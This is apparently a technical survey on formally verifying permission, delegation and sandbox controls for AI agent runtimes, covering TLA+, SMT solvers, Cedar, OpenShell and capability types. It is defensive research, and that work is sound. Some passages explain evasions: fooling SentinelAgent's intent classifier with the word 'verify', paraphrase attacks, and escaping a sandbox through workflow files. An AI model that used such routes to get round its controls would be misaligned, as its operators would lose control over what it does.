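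Some lines are assumptions that an engineer would have to check against the product. For example, `EndTurn` stops every child, but a runtime with background agents may let a child continue into the next turn.

### The revocation counterexample and two repairs

From the initial state, `Start` leads to eight new states, `Revoke` to three and `ReadUntrusted` to one. `EndTurn` changes nothing, so TLC skips its result. All twelve new states satisfy `Attenuation`. The next round of the search finds a violation:

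| Step | Action | P[1] | P[2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial state | read, write, net | none |
| 1 | `Start({"net"})` | read, write, net | net |
| 2 | `Revoke("net")` | read, write | net |

This run is shorter than the one in the earlier table because the search leaves out everything that isn't needed to produce the violation. The fault requires only one child and one permission.

One repair is to cascade the revocation, removing the permission from every agent in the same step:

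```
P' = [a \in 1..3 |-> P[a] \ {r}]
```

TLC would then visit 919 states and find no violation of either invariant. Of these states, 16 have one agent running, 135 have two and 768 have three. The variables could take 98,304 combinations of values, but the actions never produce most of them.

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a delegation design with cascading revocation. When its central service detects a violation, it revokes the offending token and every token descended from it. How soon this takes effect depends on the tool. High-risk tools check with the service before every call, so a revoked agent cannot use them. Medium-risk tools check at fixed intervals, so a revoked agent may be able to act for up to one interval. For low-risk tools, the service relies on audits afterwards. A model of the whole design would therefore need the version of the invariant that allows a delay.

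The other repair leaves `Revoke` alone and checks the weaker at-start version of the invariant. The original design satisfies this version in all 2,928 reachable states, although 2,009 of them violate the at-all-times version. This pass provides little evidence, because the at-start version only repeats the line `S \subseteq P[n]` in `Start`. The product's designers have to decide whether a child may keep a permission its parent has lost, and the model checker can only show them which states that choice would allow.

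A variable's name can hide the choice. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) gives a TLA+ invariant that requires whatever one agent delegates to another to be a subset of `original_caps`, the first agent's original capabilities. A later revocation does not change that set, so the invariant would miss the two-step trace above, though it would catch an agent that passes on a permission it never received.

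### A check that comes too early

The model treats starting a child as one indivisible step. In a real runtime, one piece of code may check the request and another may create the child a few milliseconds later, with other work in between. To represent this, an engineer would split `Start` into a check, which stores the approved set, and a commit, which creates the child with that set. Even with cascading revocation, the outcome now depends on the order:

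| Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|
| Check, commit, revoke | The cascade removes net from parent and child |
| Revoke, check | The runtime refuses the request |
| Check, revoke, commit | The child starts with net, which its parent no longer has |

The cascade reaches only running agents, and in the last case the child does not exist yet. A test that runs the operations one after the other will always pass. The runtime can avoid the fault by locking the permissions between check and commit, or by checking again at the commit. *AGENTCAP* checks again and never relies on a stored result that a token "was valid".

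A race can also break a budget, even when every calculation seems reasonable. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a user who authorises two workers to make one payment each. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The controller treats A as failed and refunds A's unit of the budget, which B then spends. Then A's payment goes through, so the workers have made three payments when the user authorised only two.

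Zhu and Wang's solution keeps the budget unit reserved until there is proof of what happened. TLC found no violation in a model of this design with two budget units and two actors, after generating 54,477 states, 16,592 of them distinct. When they restored the rule that refunds a unit after a timeout, TLC found an unsafe refund at depth 4.

The number of possible orders grows quickly. Three operations of five steps each can interleave in 756,756 ways, and an ordinary test runs one of them. An explicit-state search covers them all, and it saves work because different orders often lead to the same state. It can also find bugs that take many steps to reach. According to slides from FM India (2023), TLC found a bug in Amazon's DynamoDB database whose shortest trace had 35 steps, after informal proofs and extensive tests with injected faults. Farokhi (2026), in *Review request*, asks TLA+ users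 for help with a model of how an agent recovers from crashes, although the code already has 321 automated tests. He is concerned about orderings that include two simultaneous attempts to restore the same agent.

### How many agents are enough

TLC can search only finitely many states, so the engineer has to fix the number of agents and permissions. The usual justification for keeping these numbers small is the small-scope hypothesis, which Cunha's *An introduction to Alloy* states as "Most bugs have small counterexamples". The revocation bug and the race fit the hypothesis, since each needs only two agents and one permission.

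A model with too few agents can miss a bug. Suppose a cascade removes a permission from an agent and its child but forgets the grandchild. The model passes with two agents and fails only when a third is added, after two starts and a revocation. If the cascade stops one level further down, the model needs four agents to expose the bug. Claude Code allows three layers of children by default, so a model of its delegation should contain a chain of at least four agents.

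Sometimes an engineer can prove that a small scope is enough. In the example, no action makes one permission depend on another, so deleting every mention of read and write from a run leaves a valid run for net alone. That run still contains any violation that involves net. Checking one permission is therefore enough for any number of them, and it shrinks the search from 919 states to 67. A rule such as "an agent with write must also have read" would break this argument.

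Without such an argument, state explosion soon limits the search. These are the reachable states of the model with cascading revocation:

| Agents | Permissions | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 67 |
| 3 | 3 | 919 |
| 5 | 3 | 18,243 |
| 3 | 10 | 12,880,205 |
| 5 | 10 | 4,156,152,969 |

Running time also grows with the size of the model. Syncline's *Formal verification*, the documentation for a file synchronisation program, reports that checking a model with two clients and one document takes less than a minute. With three clients and two documents, checking can take 5 to 30 minutes and explore millions of states.

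Published models of agent systems are small. Zheng and Zhang used two or three agents and two capabilities. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) checked two agents, four capabilities, three resources and a ledger of at most five entries. Models also need limits on anything that can grow, such as a message queue. TLC normally does not explore beyond such a limit, so it can miss a problem just past it. *TraceFix* (2026), a tool that repairs coordination between agents, makes each queue limit an invariant, so an overflow shows up as a violation.

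Alloy, a modelling language by Daniel Jackson, uses bounds in a different way. A TLA+ model describes how states change, while an Alloy model describes relations between things and asks whether any arrangement breaks a rule. Jackson (2019), in *Alloy*, presents it as a response to both the successes and the limitations of model checkers. It is convenient for checking statements about delegation trees of every shape:

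```
sig Permission {}
sig Agent { parent: lone Agent, perms: set Permission }

fact  { all c: Agent, p: c.parent  | c.perms in p.perms }
assert Ancestors { all c: Agent, a: c.^parent | c.perms in a.perms }
check Ancestors for 4
```

The fact limits each agent to its parent's permissions, and the assertion extends the limit to every ancestor. With exactly four agents and four permissions, there are 40,960,000 ways to fill in the two relations, including some in which agents are their own ancestors. Alloy translates the question into one large logical formula instead of listing them all, and gives it to a solver, which finds no counterexample here.

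TLA+ suits the runtime in this section better because both faults depend on the order of events. Alloy is better for checking properties of a single state, such as whether overlapping permission rules can give a child more permissions than its parent. Since version 6, Alloy can also model state changes, so this division is less strict than it was.

### OpenClaw's models

OpenClaw, an open-source agent runtime that people use through messaging apps, is one of the few products with a published list of model-checked claims. OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* describes a suite of TLA+ models, each covering one part of the runtime. Many claims also have a deliberately broken model in which TLC must find a violation.

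| Part of the runtime | Claim | Models that must pass | Models that must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | A token or password keeps out unauthenticated attackers | 2 | 1 |
| Commands on connected machines | A command must be on an allowlist and declared, and needs live approval if configured; nobody can reuse an approval | 2 | 2 |
| Pairing requests (new senders asking for access) | Requests expire, and their number stays under a cap | 2 | 2 |
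| Group chats | An unauthorised control command cannot get round the rule that users must mention the agent | 1 | 1 |
| Sessions | Direct messages from different people stay apart unless someone links or configures them otherwise | 1 | 1 |
| Overlapping pairing requests | The cap holds, and no duplicates appear | 4 | 4 |
| Retried or split messages | The runtime handles each event once, and its parts keep one identity | 4 | 4 |
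| Session settings | Specific settings override general ones, and links join only the listed identities | 2 | 2 |

The models for overlapping pairing requests cover the same kind of race as the one involving a child that starts too late. When one place is free, two requests can both pass the check before either writes, and then both take the place. The model that must pass does the check and the write in a single step, while the broken version does them separately.

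The broken models matter because a model can pass when its invariant is too weak or when a mistake prevents the dangerous action from ever happening. If TLC finds the planted bug, the invariant can detect at least that bug. Zhu and Wang also keep a short trace in which their model performs a legitimate merging of budgets, which shows that the safe result doesn't come from a model that never merges anything. They warn that one of their checks is weak evidence for its main claim, because the model stores a single location for each budget unit and so cannot represent a unit in two places.

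According to OpenClaw, the models in its suite may diverge from the TypeScript implementation, the results hold only within the bounds that TLC explores, and some claims assume correct deployment and configuration.

Outsiders currently cannot rerun the checks. According to OpenClaw's *Formal verification* page, the models' repository is not publicly reachable, and readers should ask the maintainers for its location. An earlier version of the page gave instructions for downloading the repository while noting that GitHub returned "Repository not found". Without the models, outsiders also cannot check whether the invariants express the claims or how many agents and messages the models include.

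None of the published claims covers what a child agent inherits from its parent, so the suite provides no evidence about the first permission invariant. OpenClaw has had bugs in how it starts child agents (discussed under property-based testing). The claims also don't cover whether trust stays low after an agent reads untrusted content.

### When the model and the code drift apart

A model can become wrong when the code changes. If a developer adds a shell tool to a group that has only harmless tools in the model, TLC will continue to pass the old group. According to OpenClaw's documentation, no automatic checks link the models to the main code repository.

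The project had started to build such a link. In *clawdbot-formal-models*, a repository under OpenClaw's former name, vignesh07 describes a script that extracts the tool groups and aliases from the source file that defines them. A planned job would have repeated the extraction on the current code and failed if the result differed from the stored copy. Such a job takes little effort and would catch the shell-tool example, but it would not detect a change in the order in which the code performs a check and a write.

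Counterexamples are another way to compare a model with its code. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled five protocols that agents use to call tools and delegate work. In the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), TLC found that an agent could pass on more capability than it had received. The specification doesn't limit such delegation, so they classify this as a design gap, not a breach of the protocol. In MCP, TLC found that a session could close while its credential stayed valid, even without an attacker.

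They then translated traces into calls to the real software libraries. Implementation tests confirmed 12 of the 35 specification-level findings, and the other 23 rest on the specifications alone. A separate category covers counterexamples caused by a mistake in the model. This is useful because when a trace fails to reproduce, the code may be safer than its specification, or the model may be wrong.

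Replay needs a failing trace, which exists only when the model violates an invariant. If the model passes, an engineer can still record what the program does and check the recording against the same invariants. Zhu and Wang did this with a prototype that stores budgets in two databases. They killed its processes nine times at chosen points, such as just before or just after it saved a payment, and a separately written checker found no violation in any of ten runs. This method has the usual limits of testing, but Zhu and Wang already knew from the model which moments were dangerous.

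### A verified delegation chain and an unverified intent check

Patil's *SentinelAgent*, published in April 2026, applies model checking to the question that OpenClaw's claims do not cover. In its design for government agencies, agents cannot delegate directly. An agent must ask a central service, which contains no generative language model, to sign a token for the child agent. The service signs only if the child's permissions are a subset of the parent's.

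Patil defines seven properties and checked six of them with TLC:

- A child's authority never exceeds its parent's.
- Every policy that applies at the start of a chain continues to apply.
- An auditor can trace each action back to the person who authorised it.
- Revocation limits the damage after a violation.
- Agents make only the API calls that their permissions allow.
- Agents return only permitted types of output.

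TLC explored two configurations, with 368,509 and 2,744,789 states, and found no violation. Patil does not give the number of agents in either configuration, so readers cannot tell how long a chain the search covered. He says that the properties hold "by construction", because the service refuses any token that would violate them, and that they depend on a correct implementation. The first property nearly restates the service's own check, so the search is more informative about whether revocation and other actions interfere with it.

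The seventh property is that a delegated task preserves the user's original intent. Patil left it out of the TLA+ model because it depends on a classifier that can be wrong. The classifier is a small language model that judges whether the delegated task contradicts the original goal, supplemented by a list of suspicious words.

| Test of the intent check | Malicious tasks caught |
|---|---|
| Classifier as downloaded, on government delegation text | 1.7% |
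| After training on 190 examples, cross-validated | 88.3% |
| Tasks that an attacker has carefully paraphrased | 13% (3 of 23) |

Training also made the classifier reject 12.3% of harmless tasks. To prevent this, Patil's system overrides a rejection if the task contains a word such as "verify" or "calculate" and none from the list of suspicious words. That reduced false alarms to zero on his benchmark. However, an attacker who knows the rule can override the classifier's rejection of a harmful task by adding "verify" and avoiding the listed words.

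The whole system stopped all 150 attacks in the benchmark, but the limits on API calls and outputs also stopped all of them without any intent check. Patil acknowledges that he designed both the benchmark and the defence, and that he built the attack categories so that the system could catch them.

The six properties differ from the seventh in what the runtime has to decide. {read} is a subset of {read, net} however an attacker words the request, so TLC can try every request in a finite model. Whether a task preserves the user's intent depends on meaning and context. Patil gives the example "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations", which could describe community support or a sale of data to insurers, and listing states can't determine which.

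A detection rate also applies only to the kind of text tested, as the fall to 13% shows. Even at 88.3%, an attacker with six independent attempts would get at least one past the classifier more often than not. Repeated attempts don't help an attacker get past the subset check, but the check permits any misuse that stays within the rules.

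## Checking a permission change with a solver

A model checker visits states one at a time, which works for a model with three named permissions. Real policies refer to file paths and web addresses, and there are infinitely many of these, so no program can try every request. A solver searches for values that make a logical formula true. An engineer can write two policies as formulas and have a solver search for a request that one allows and the other denies.

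For a proposed permission change, the containment query is:

there is a request x such that new(x) and not old(x)

Here `new(x)` means that the new policy allows request `x`, and `old(x)` means that the old one does. If the new policy allows no request that the old one denies, the change doesn't widen anyone's permissions. Otherwise, the solver returns such a request, so a reviewer can judge that one request instead of comparing two policy files. With the child's policy as `new` and the parent's as `old`, the same query checks the first invariant at a single moment.

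### A file-and-network policy solved by hand

Suppose a coding agent has the following permissions:

- It may read any file whose path begins with `/work/`.
- It may write to those files, except where the path begins with `/work/.git`.
- It may send GET requests to `api.github.com`.

The agent now needs to edit `/work/.gitignore` and download an archive from `codeload.github.com`, and the policy blocks both. A developer proposes two small edits. The write exception gets a final slash, so that it protects only git's own folder, and the network rule now accepts any host that ends in `github.com`. With op for the operation, p for the path and h for the host, the formulas are:

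```
old(x) =  (op = read  and p begins "/work/")
       or (op = write and p begins "/work/" and not p begins "/work/.git")
       or (op = GET   and h = "api.github.com")

new(x) =  (op = read  and p begins "/work/")
       or (op = write and p begins "/work/" and not p begins "/work/.git/")
       or (op = GET   and h ends "github.com")
```

Each request has only one operation, so we can solve the query separately for each:

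- For a read, p must begin with `/work/` to pass the new policy and must not begin with it to fail the old one. This is a contradiction, so there is no solution.
- For a write, p must begin with `/work/.git` but not with `/work/.git/`. The intended file, `/work/.gitignore`, is a solution, but so is `/work/.github/workflows/deploy.yml`.
- For a GET request, h must end in `github.com` and differ from `api.github.com`. The intended host is a solution, but so is `evilgithub.com`, a different domain that an attacker could control.

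The extra write permission is dangerous because GitHub runs the commands in `.github/workflows` files on its own servers. An agent that can edit and push these files can run code outside its sandbox.

A solver returns one solution at a time, and the first may be a request the developer intended. The developer can exclude the two intended requests from the query and run it again, so that any solution is an unintended request. If the developer then replaces both patterns with exact entries for `/work/.gitignore` and `codeload.github.com`, the query has no solution.

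The containment query can miss problems when the formulas leave out details such as how paths are resolved. The path `/work/../etc/passwd` begins with `/work/`, but an operating system would open `/etc/passwd`. Both policies have the same read rule, so the query cannot detect this problem, and the runtime has to resolve paths before it applies the policy. The query also only compares the new policy with the old one, so if the old policy allows too much, the new one can allow just as much and still pass.

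### What SAT and SMT solvers do

A SAT solver works on formulas whose variables are either true or false. It picks a value for one variable, works out what follows, and continues until it either satisfies the formula or reaches a contradiction. It derives a new condition from each contradiction to rule out the choices that caused it, then backtracks. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, but one such condition can eliminate a huge number of them.

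SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. An SMT solver, such as Z3 or cvc5, adds components that handle strings, numbers and other kinds of data. It first treats each condition in the policy as a true-or-false variable. Suppose it sets "p begins with `/work/.git/`" to true and "p begins with `/work/.git`" to false. The string component rejects this combination because no path fits it, and the solver records that the first condition implies the second. Once the truth values are consistent, the string component produces a path that matches them.

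An SMT solver can also return "unknown", for example when it runs out of time. A permission check should treat that answer as a failure.

The policy language determines whether a solver can always settle the question in principle. Suppose a policy combines a fixed number of tests on each request, and its text patterns use only wildcards. A program can convert each pattern into a finite-state machine, combine the machines into one that accepts exactly the requests that satisfy new(x) and not old(x), and check whether it accepts anything. Bounded integers also keep the question decidable because they have finitely many values. Unbounded loops, calls to arbitrary code, and multiplication of unbounded integers can each make it undecidable.

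The containment query compares two fixed policies on a single request, so the 1976 undecidability result for permission systems doesn't apply. That result concerned sequences of commands that change the permissions.

### Cedar and its proved translation

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. It has no loops or user-defined functions, and its text patterns support only wildcards. According to *Cedar*, the project's page at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the language's designers balanced its features so that policies have a sound, complete and decidable logical encoding.

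AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a compiler that turns Cedar policies into SMT formulas, and a command-line tool that compares two sets of policies. The tool gives one of four verdicts, which correspond to running the containment query in both directions:

| Does the new policy allow anything the old one denies? | Does the old policy allow anything the new one denies? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
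| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | More permissive |
| No | Yes | Less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

A developer who rewrites a policy and wants to keep its meaning also needs to check that the new version allows everything the old one did. In AWS's example, users of a photo-sharing application may view photos they own and public image files. A developer splits this policy into three rules: one for owners, one for image files and one that forbids access to private files. In Cedar a forbid rule overrides every permit, so owners lose access to their own private photos. A check for added permissions alone would pass this change, but the comparison tool reports "Less Permissive". Moving the privacy condition into the rule for image files makes the two versions equivalent.

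The formulas must also match what Cedar policies mean. AWS wrote the compiler in Lean, a programming language that also supports machine-checked proofs, and proved that the translation is sound (if the analysis finds no violation, none exists) and complete (if it reports a violation, some request does violate the property). The proof doesn't cover the evaluator that applications run, which is separate code that AWS checks against a Lean version by random testing (discussed under property-based testing). It also doesn't cover the data that an application supplies. If the application labels a private photo as public, a correct policy will let strangers see it.

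### OpenShell's policy prover

NVIDIA's OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, with a supervisor outside it that checks network requests. The product page, *OpenShell*, lists a policy prover as one of the system's four main parts. The prover either proves that an agent's modelled permissions, including access through connected services, stay within a boundary set by the operator, or finds a concrete action that exceeds it. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, presents this task as the same problem AWS had already tackled for its cloud access policies, now applied to agents.

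*feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness checks*, a development proposal for OpenShell by zredlined, would compare each new policy with a maximum that the security team has approved. This prevents a series of small approvals from adding up to far more authority than anyone intended. But a change can stay below the maximum and still be much too broad. For example, an agent that is blocked from reading one GitHub issue might request access to everything in the repository. The proposal therefore includes a second check, a "narrowness budget", which such a request would exceed. By default, the budget would allow one new endpoint and one program per update and forbid wildcards that cover whole folder trees.

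A draft implementation followed in June 2026. *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover* (zredlined, 2026) uses Z3 to model the program making a network request and the request's host, port, protocol layer, method and path. The draft gives a high score to replacing an inspected web rule with raw network access, because the policy can no longer distinguish a GET from a POST.

The draft did not yet model deny rules, query parameters, MCP tools or network address ranges. It returned "unsupported" for policies that use them, so it would not have approved the worked example, where the write rule depends on an exception. Rejecting these policies is inconvenient but safe, whereas modeling a feature wrongly is a more serious risk. For instance, a review of the draft found that read-only WebSocket access should not imply permission to send text. If the formula for the maximum policy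 contained that mistake, the solver could approve an agent that sends data over a read-only connection.

The proposal also lists separate files for the rules that the runtime enforces, written in a language called Rego, and for the prover's model of them, so the model can stop matching the rules. Moving to Cedar could reduce this risk if the prover uses Cedar's translation, which has been proved correct.

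*Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives three reasons for adopting Cedar: decidable policy comparison, an open industry standard, and a path to temporal policies. A temporal policy makes permission depend on earlier events, as in "no network access after reading an untrusted page". An ordinary policy can approximate this by checking a trust bit attached to each request, but the solver's result then depends on the runtime having set the bit correctly.

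### AWS Greenlight

AWS's Greenlight service applies automated reasoning to policies for agents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that Greenlight blocks all tools and network destinations by default. A language model drafts policies from material a company selects, such as its procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Greenlight then looks for conflicting rules and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. A team can see which scenarios and recorded calls a change would block before accepting it. Greenlight enforces approved policies outside the agent's harness, at a gateway for tool calls or in an open-source sandbox.

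The recorded calls help find legitimate work that a new policy would interrupt, but only work that agents have already tried. The company relies on the people who approve the drafted rules to check that the rules match what its procedures mean.

These tools were at different stages in early December 2026:

| Tool | Available | Announced or in development |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar Analysis | Open-source compiler and comparison tool | |
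| OpenShell | Policy prover, as part of the product NVIDIA describes | In Raman's November post, further prover work and temporal policies under "What's coming" |
| Greenlight | Preview, with policy drafting, checks and enforcement | Support for multi-agent systems |

Greenlight's lack of multi-agent support matters for the first invariant. A solver can compare a child's policy with its parent's only after the runtime has worked out both, including any approvals granted during the session.

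### When a wider permission breaks a workflow

The containment query assumes that a request gets the same answer regardless of what came before, which is false for permissions that an agent can use up. In an example from *Agenra*, a policy language with an enforcement program written in Lean, a task may delete each of two files, A and B, once (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026).

The runtime keeps an ordered list of permissions. The first allows one deletion of B, and the second allows one deletion of A. For each request, the runtime uses the first permission that matches and has uses left. Now a developer widens the first permission to cover either file:

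| Requests, in order | Old permissions | After widening the first |
|---|---|---|
| A | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| B | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| B, A | Both succeed | Both succeed |
| A, B | Both succeed | **B fails** |
| A, A | Second A fails | **Both succeed** |

At the start of the task, both policies allow the same single requests, so the containment query finds no difference in either direction. But under the new policy, deleting A uses up the first permission. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can't go on to delete B, which is legitimate, but can delete A a second time, which is forbidden.

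A better rule for choosing permissions would help in this case, since the runtime could save the wider permission for B, but it wouldn't help in general. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the agent first requests A. The runtime must count the request against one of them without knowing whether the agent will need B or C next, and either choice can be wrong. Barth and Mitchell proved a general version of this result in 2006 for digital media licences.

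### Comparing ledgers instead of requests

Agenra's remedy is to compare the two policies' ledgers, which record how much of each permission remains. It looks for a relation between old and new ledgers, called a simulation, with two properties:

1. The relation includes the pair of starting ledgers.
2. For every pair in the relation and every request that the old ledger can pay for, the new ledger can pay for it too, and the relation also includes the resulting pair.

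If a simulation exists, every sequence of requests that worked under the old policy still works under the new one. The starting ledgers match, and each successful step leads to another matching pair, so no sequence of any length can reach a request that only the old policy allows.

The widened permission fails this test in two steps. Both ledgers start at (1, 1), with one use left in each permission. After A, the old ledger is (1, 0) and the new one is (0, 1). The old ledger still allows B but the new one doesn't, so no simulation exists.

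Adding a second one-use permission for A at the end of the list passes the check. The runtime searches in order, so it still charges the same original permission whenever one is available. The relation can require the first two entries of one ledger to equal the first two of the other. Agenra can recognise this kind of change from its structure, and can do the same for larger quotas and for swaps between permissions that never match the same request. For other changes with finite quotas, a Python program proposes a relation and Lean checks it, so a mistake in the proposal cannot produce a false certificate.

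Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tested the method on 51 policy changes, including all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions. A separate program explored every allowed sequence to determine which changes preserved all existing workflows. Agenra certified all 21 changes that preserved them and none of the other 30. The structural rules were enough for 16 of the 21, and the other five needed an explicit simulation.

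The researchers wrote all 51 changes themselves, so the perfect score doesn't show how often Agenra would succeed on changes in real products. Agenra can also reject a change that preserves every workflow, as it did in a separate study of software licence pools. It assumes the runtime handles one call at a time, so it doesn't cover the races described under model checking.

Agenra certified one change from a real product, the open-source app builder Dyad, which had raised its agent's free quota from five messages to ten. Dyad's code refunds failed messages and resets the quota after a time, but Agenra's model does neither, so the result covers only successful messages within one quota period.

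### Preserving workflows is not the same as safety

A certificate from Agenra means that the new policy allows every sequence the old one did. It says nothing about what else the new policy allows. Adding the second permission for A preserves every workflow, and it also lets the agent delete A twice. Four of the changes that Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tried on the two-file example show that either property can hold without the other:

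| Change to the original list | Are all single requests still allowed? | Workflows preserved | Does it allow a forbidden sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the first permission to A or B | Yes | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| Add a second permission for A | Yes | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Remove the permission for A | No | 1 of 6 | No |
| Reverse the order | Yes | 6 of 6 | No |

The six workflows are deleting A alone, deleting B alone, and deleting both in either order, as one batch or as separate calls.

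The first permission invariant needs the opposite inclusion, that the new policy allows no sequence the old one denied. Swapping the two ledgers in the simulation would prove this. Every request that the new ledger allows would then need a matching charge in the old one, and the second permission for A would fail this test.

For other safety rules, Agenra searches for a forbidden run up to a chosen length. In one application, an agent must remove the private fields from a report, look up Alice's address and send her the result once. With a quota of one, a search of runs up to eight events long found no violation. The workflow check had accepted a change that raised the quota to two, but the search found that the changed version allows a run that sends the report twice, each time with a fresh approval.

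The time these searches take grows quickly with the event limit, from 0.8 seconds at six events to about 154 seconds at eight. A short limit can also give a misleading pass, because the agent may not have enough steps to send anything. Agenra labels such a result "vacuous", and did so for this application at limits of four and five events.

### When a language model supplies the facts

In the examples so far, a person or a program states which permissions exist, and the solver compares them. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to produce much of the solver's input. The model reads the task's text and extracts the user's intent, the data that needs protection, the proposed actions and any conditions, such as "run the tests before committing". A fixed procedure converts this into a permission graph, whose nodes are data and actions and whose edges show what depends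 on what. FAVA also adds facts from the tool calls it observes, and checks the graph again before each action with outside effects.

Suppose a file has the label "secret" and an agent tries to send a message that uses its contents. The label passes along the edge from the file to the message. A policy rule forbids any node from having both the label "secret" and permission to send over the network. Sending the message requires that permission, so the solver cannot satisfy all the conditions, and FAVA blocks the action. Here "no solution" means that the action breaks a rule, which is the opposite of its meaning in the containment query.

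The proof assumes that the graph is correct. If the language model fails to label the file as secret, the conditions have a solution and the solver finds no violation. An attacker who can influence the text the model reads may be able to cause this mistake, so the guarantee does not hold under the worst-case assumption about model output. Facts taken directly from observed tool calls don't have this weakness, provided the runtime records them correctly.

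FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 test cases, but the total conceals a large difference between kinds of input:

| Test cases | Harmful cases blocked | Harmless cases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OctoBench and OpenAgentSafety | 497 of 504 | 3 of 72 |
| ActPlane, with structured or labelled input | 134 of 134 | 91 of 91 |

On the first two benchmarks, FAVA was right in 500 of 576 cases, while a guard that blocked everything would have been right in 504. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that FAVA favours security over usefulness, blocking a task when the extracted information looks sensitive or ambiguous even if the solver has found no forbidden flow. FAVA's high rate of blocking harmful cases is therefore weak evidence that the language model extracted the right facts. FAVA made no errors on the ActPlane cases, where the input already had the structure or labels it needed.

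## Ruling out violations with capability types and typestate

A solver can prove that a child's policy is narrower than its parent's, but the proof doesn't help if part of the runtime doesn't check the policy. If types record which actions each piece of code may perform, the compiler can reject code that skips the check or exceeds those permissions.

A compiler checks only code, and a model's tool call is usually structured text. Developers can still use capability types and typestate in the runtime's source code to make sure that no path skips a check. If an agent acts by writing short programs instead of making tool calls, the runtime can compile each program before running it.

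### Authority as a value

In most languages, any function can open any file if it knows the path. Suppose a runtime has a tool that compresses a folder and writes a log to a path the caller chooses. A child agent that is not allowed to write to `.git/config` passes that path for the log. The tool runs with the runtime's permissions, so it overwrites the file. Hardy called this problem the confused deputy in 1988. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) recall in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* that such a program draws authority from two sources and cannot keep them separate.

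An object capability is an ordinary program value, such as an open file, that both identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it. Code can act on the resource only by calling the value's methods. The language must make capabilities unforgeable, so that code cannot build one from a path or a number. Code can obtain a capability only by receiving it from other code or deriving it from one it already has. In the example, the tool could write to `.git/config` only if the child gave it a writable file value for that file, and the child doesn't have one.

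If every effect requires a capability, a parent can pass a child only the capabilities it holds. But an ordinary type does not show where a capability goes next. A function that receives a file may return another function that retains access to the file, and the caller cannot tell this from the type.

### Types that list capabilities

Capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, adds this information to the type. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, describe types with a capture set, which lists every capability a value might use:

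| Function type | Capabilities the function may use |
|---|---|
| `String -> Int` | None, so the function is pure |
| `String ->{log} Int` | `log` |
| `String ->{log, net} Int` | `log` and `net` |
| `String => Int` | Any |

A function with a smaller capture set can stand in for one with a larger set, but not the reverse. This is the same subset order that the first permission invariant uses, and a developer can apply it to a child's task:

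```scala
def runReader(docs: DocBase^)(task: () ->{docs} String): String = task()

runReader(docs)(() => docs.search("contract"))            // accepted
runReader(docs)(() => net.post(docs.search("contract")))  // rejected
```

The `^` mark makes the compiler track `docs` as a capability. The second task also uses `net`, so its capture set is {docs, net}, which is not a subset of {docs}. The compiler therefore rejects the task, regardless of what it would send.

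Pure functions make it possible to compute with secret data without revealing it. TACIT, the system that Odersky and colleagues built, wraps such data in a type called `Classified`. Its `map` method applies a function to the hidden value and wraps the result again, but accepts only pure functions:

```scala
val key: Classified[String] = readClassified("keys/deploy.txt")

key.map(k => k.length)                // accepted: the result is also classified
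key.map(k => { report.write(k); k })  // rejected: the function uses `report`
```

Printing the first result to the agent produces only `Classified(****)`. The second function has the type `String ->{report} String`, but `map` requires an empty capture set.

The same mechanism limits how long a capability lasts. In TACIT, code gets access to files only inside a block:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/work") { fs =>
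  fs.access("notes.txt").read()         // accepted: returns text
}

requestFileSystem("/work") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("notes.txt").read()   // rejected: returns a function that uses fs
}
```

The second block tries to return a function that would read the file later. The function's type mentions `fs`, which exists only inside the block, so the result has no valid type outside it. If a child runs only within its parent's block, both lose the capability when the block ends. But capture sets do not change while the program runs, so if a user revokes access before the block ends, the runtime has to enforce the revocation.

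According to *What's in the Box* (2025), capture checking took less than 15% of the time needed to compile Scala's standard library. Machine-checked proofs cover the core type system, and *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds a Lean proof for an extension that can refer to whole kinds of capabilities, for example to exclude one kind of effect. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that a further proof is needed to show that TACIT's restricted version of Scala provides its intended guarantees.

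### TACIT's threat model and safe mode

An agent that uses TACIT sends Scala code through an MCP tool. A compiler checks the code, and if it passes, an interactive Scala session runs it. The code accesses files, commands and the network only through TACIT's library.

Odersky and colleagues assume that the cloud model behind the agent may cooperate fully with an attacker. They also distrust the agent's setup, all the code it submits, and everything it reads from files, web pages and tools. They trust the compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs the compiled code and, optionally, a local language model that is allowed to read classified data. An agent can use the local model to summarise a secret contract, but the summary comes back classified, and the user reads it through a separate output channel.

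Ordinary Scala has features that would defeat this scheme. For example, a type cast could give the function that uses `report` the type of a pure function. Scala's *Safe Mode* documentation describes a subset of the language that forbids unchecked casts, reflection (looking up program parts by name at run time) and annotations that switch off checks. The subset also allows only global objects with safe implementations.

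Code can still throw exceptions, because almost any operation can fail and tracking every failure in types would be impractical. An exception's message could contain a secret, so TACIT catches exceptions at run time and turns them into ordinary failure values.

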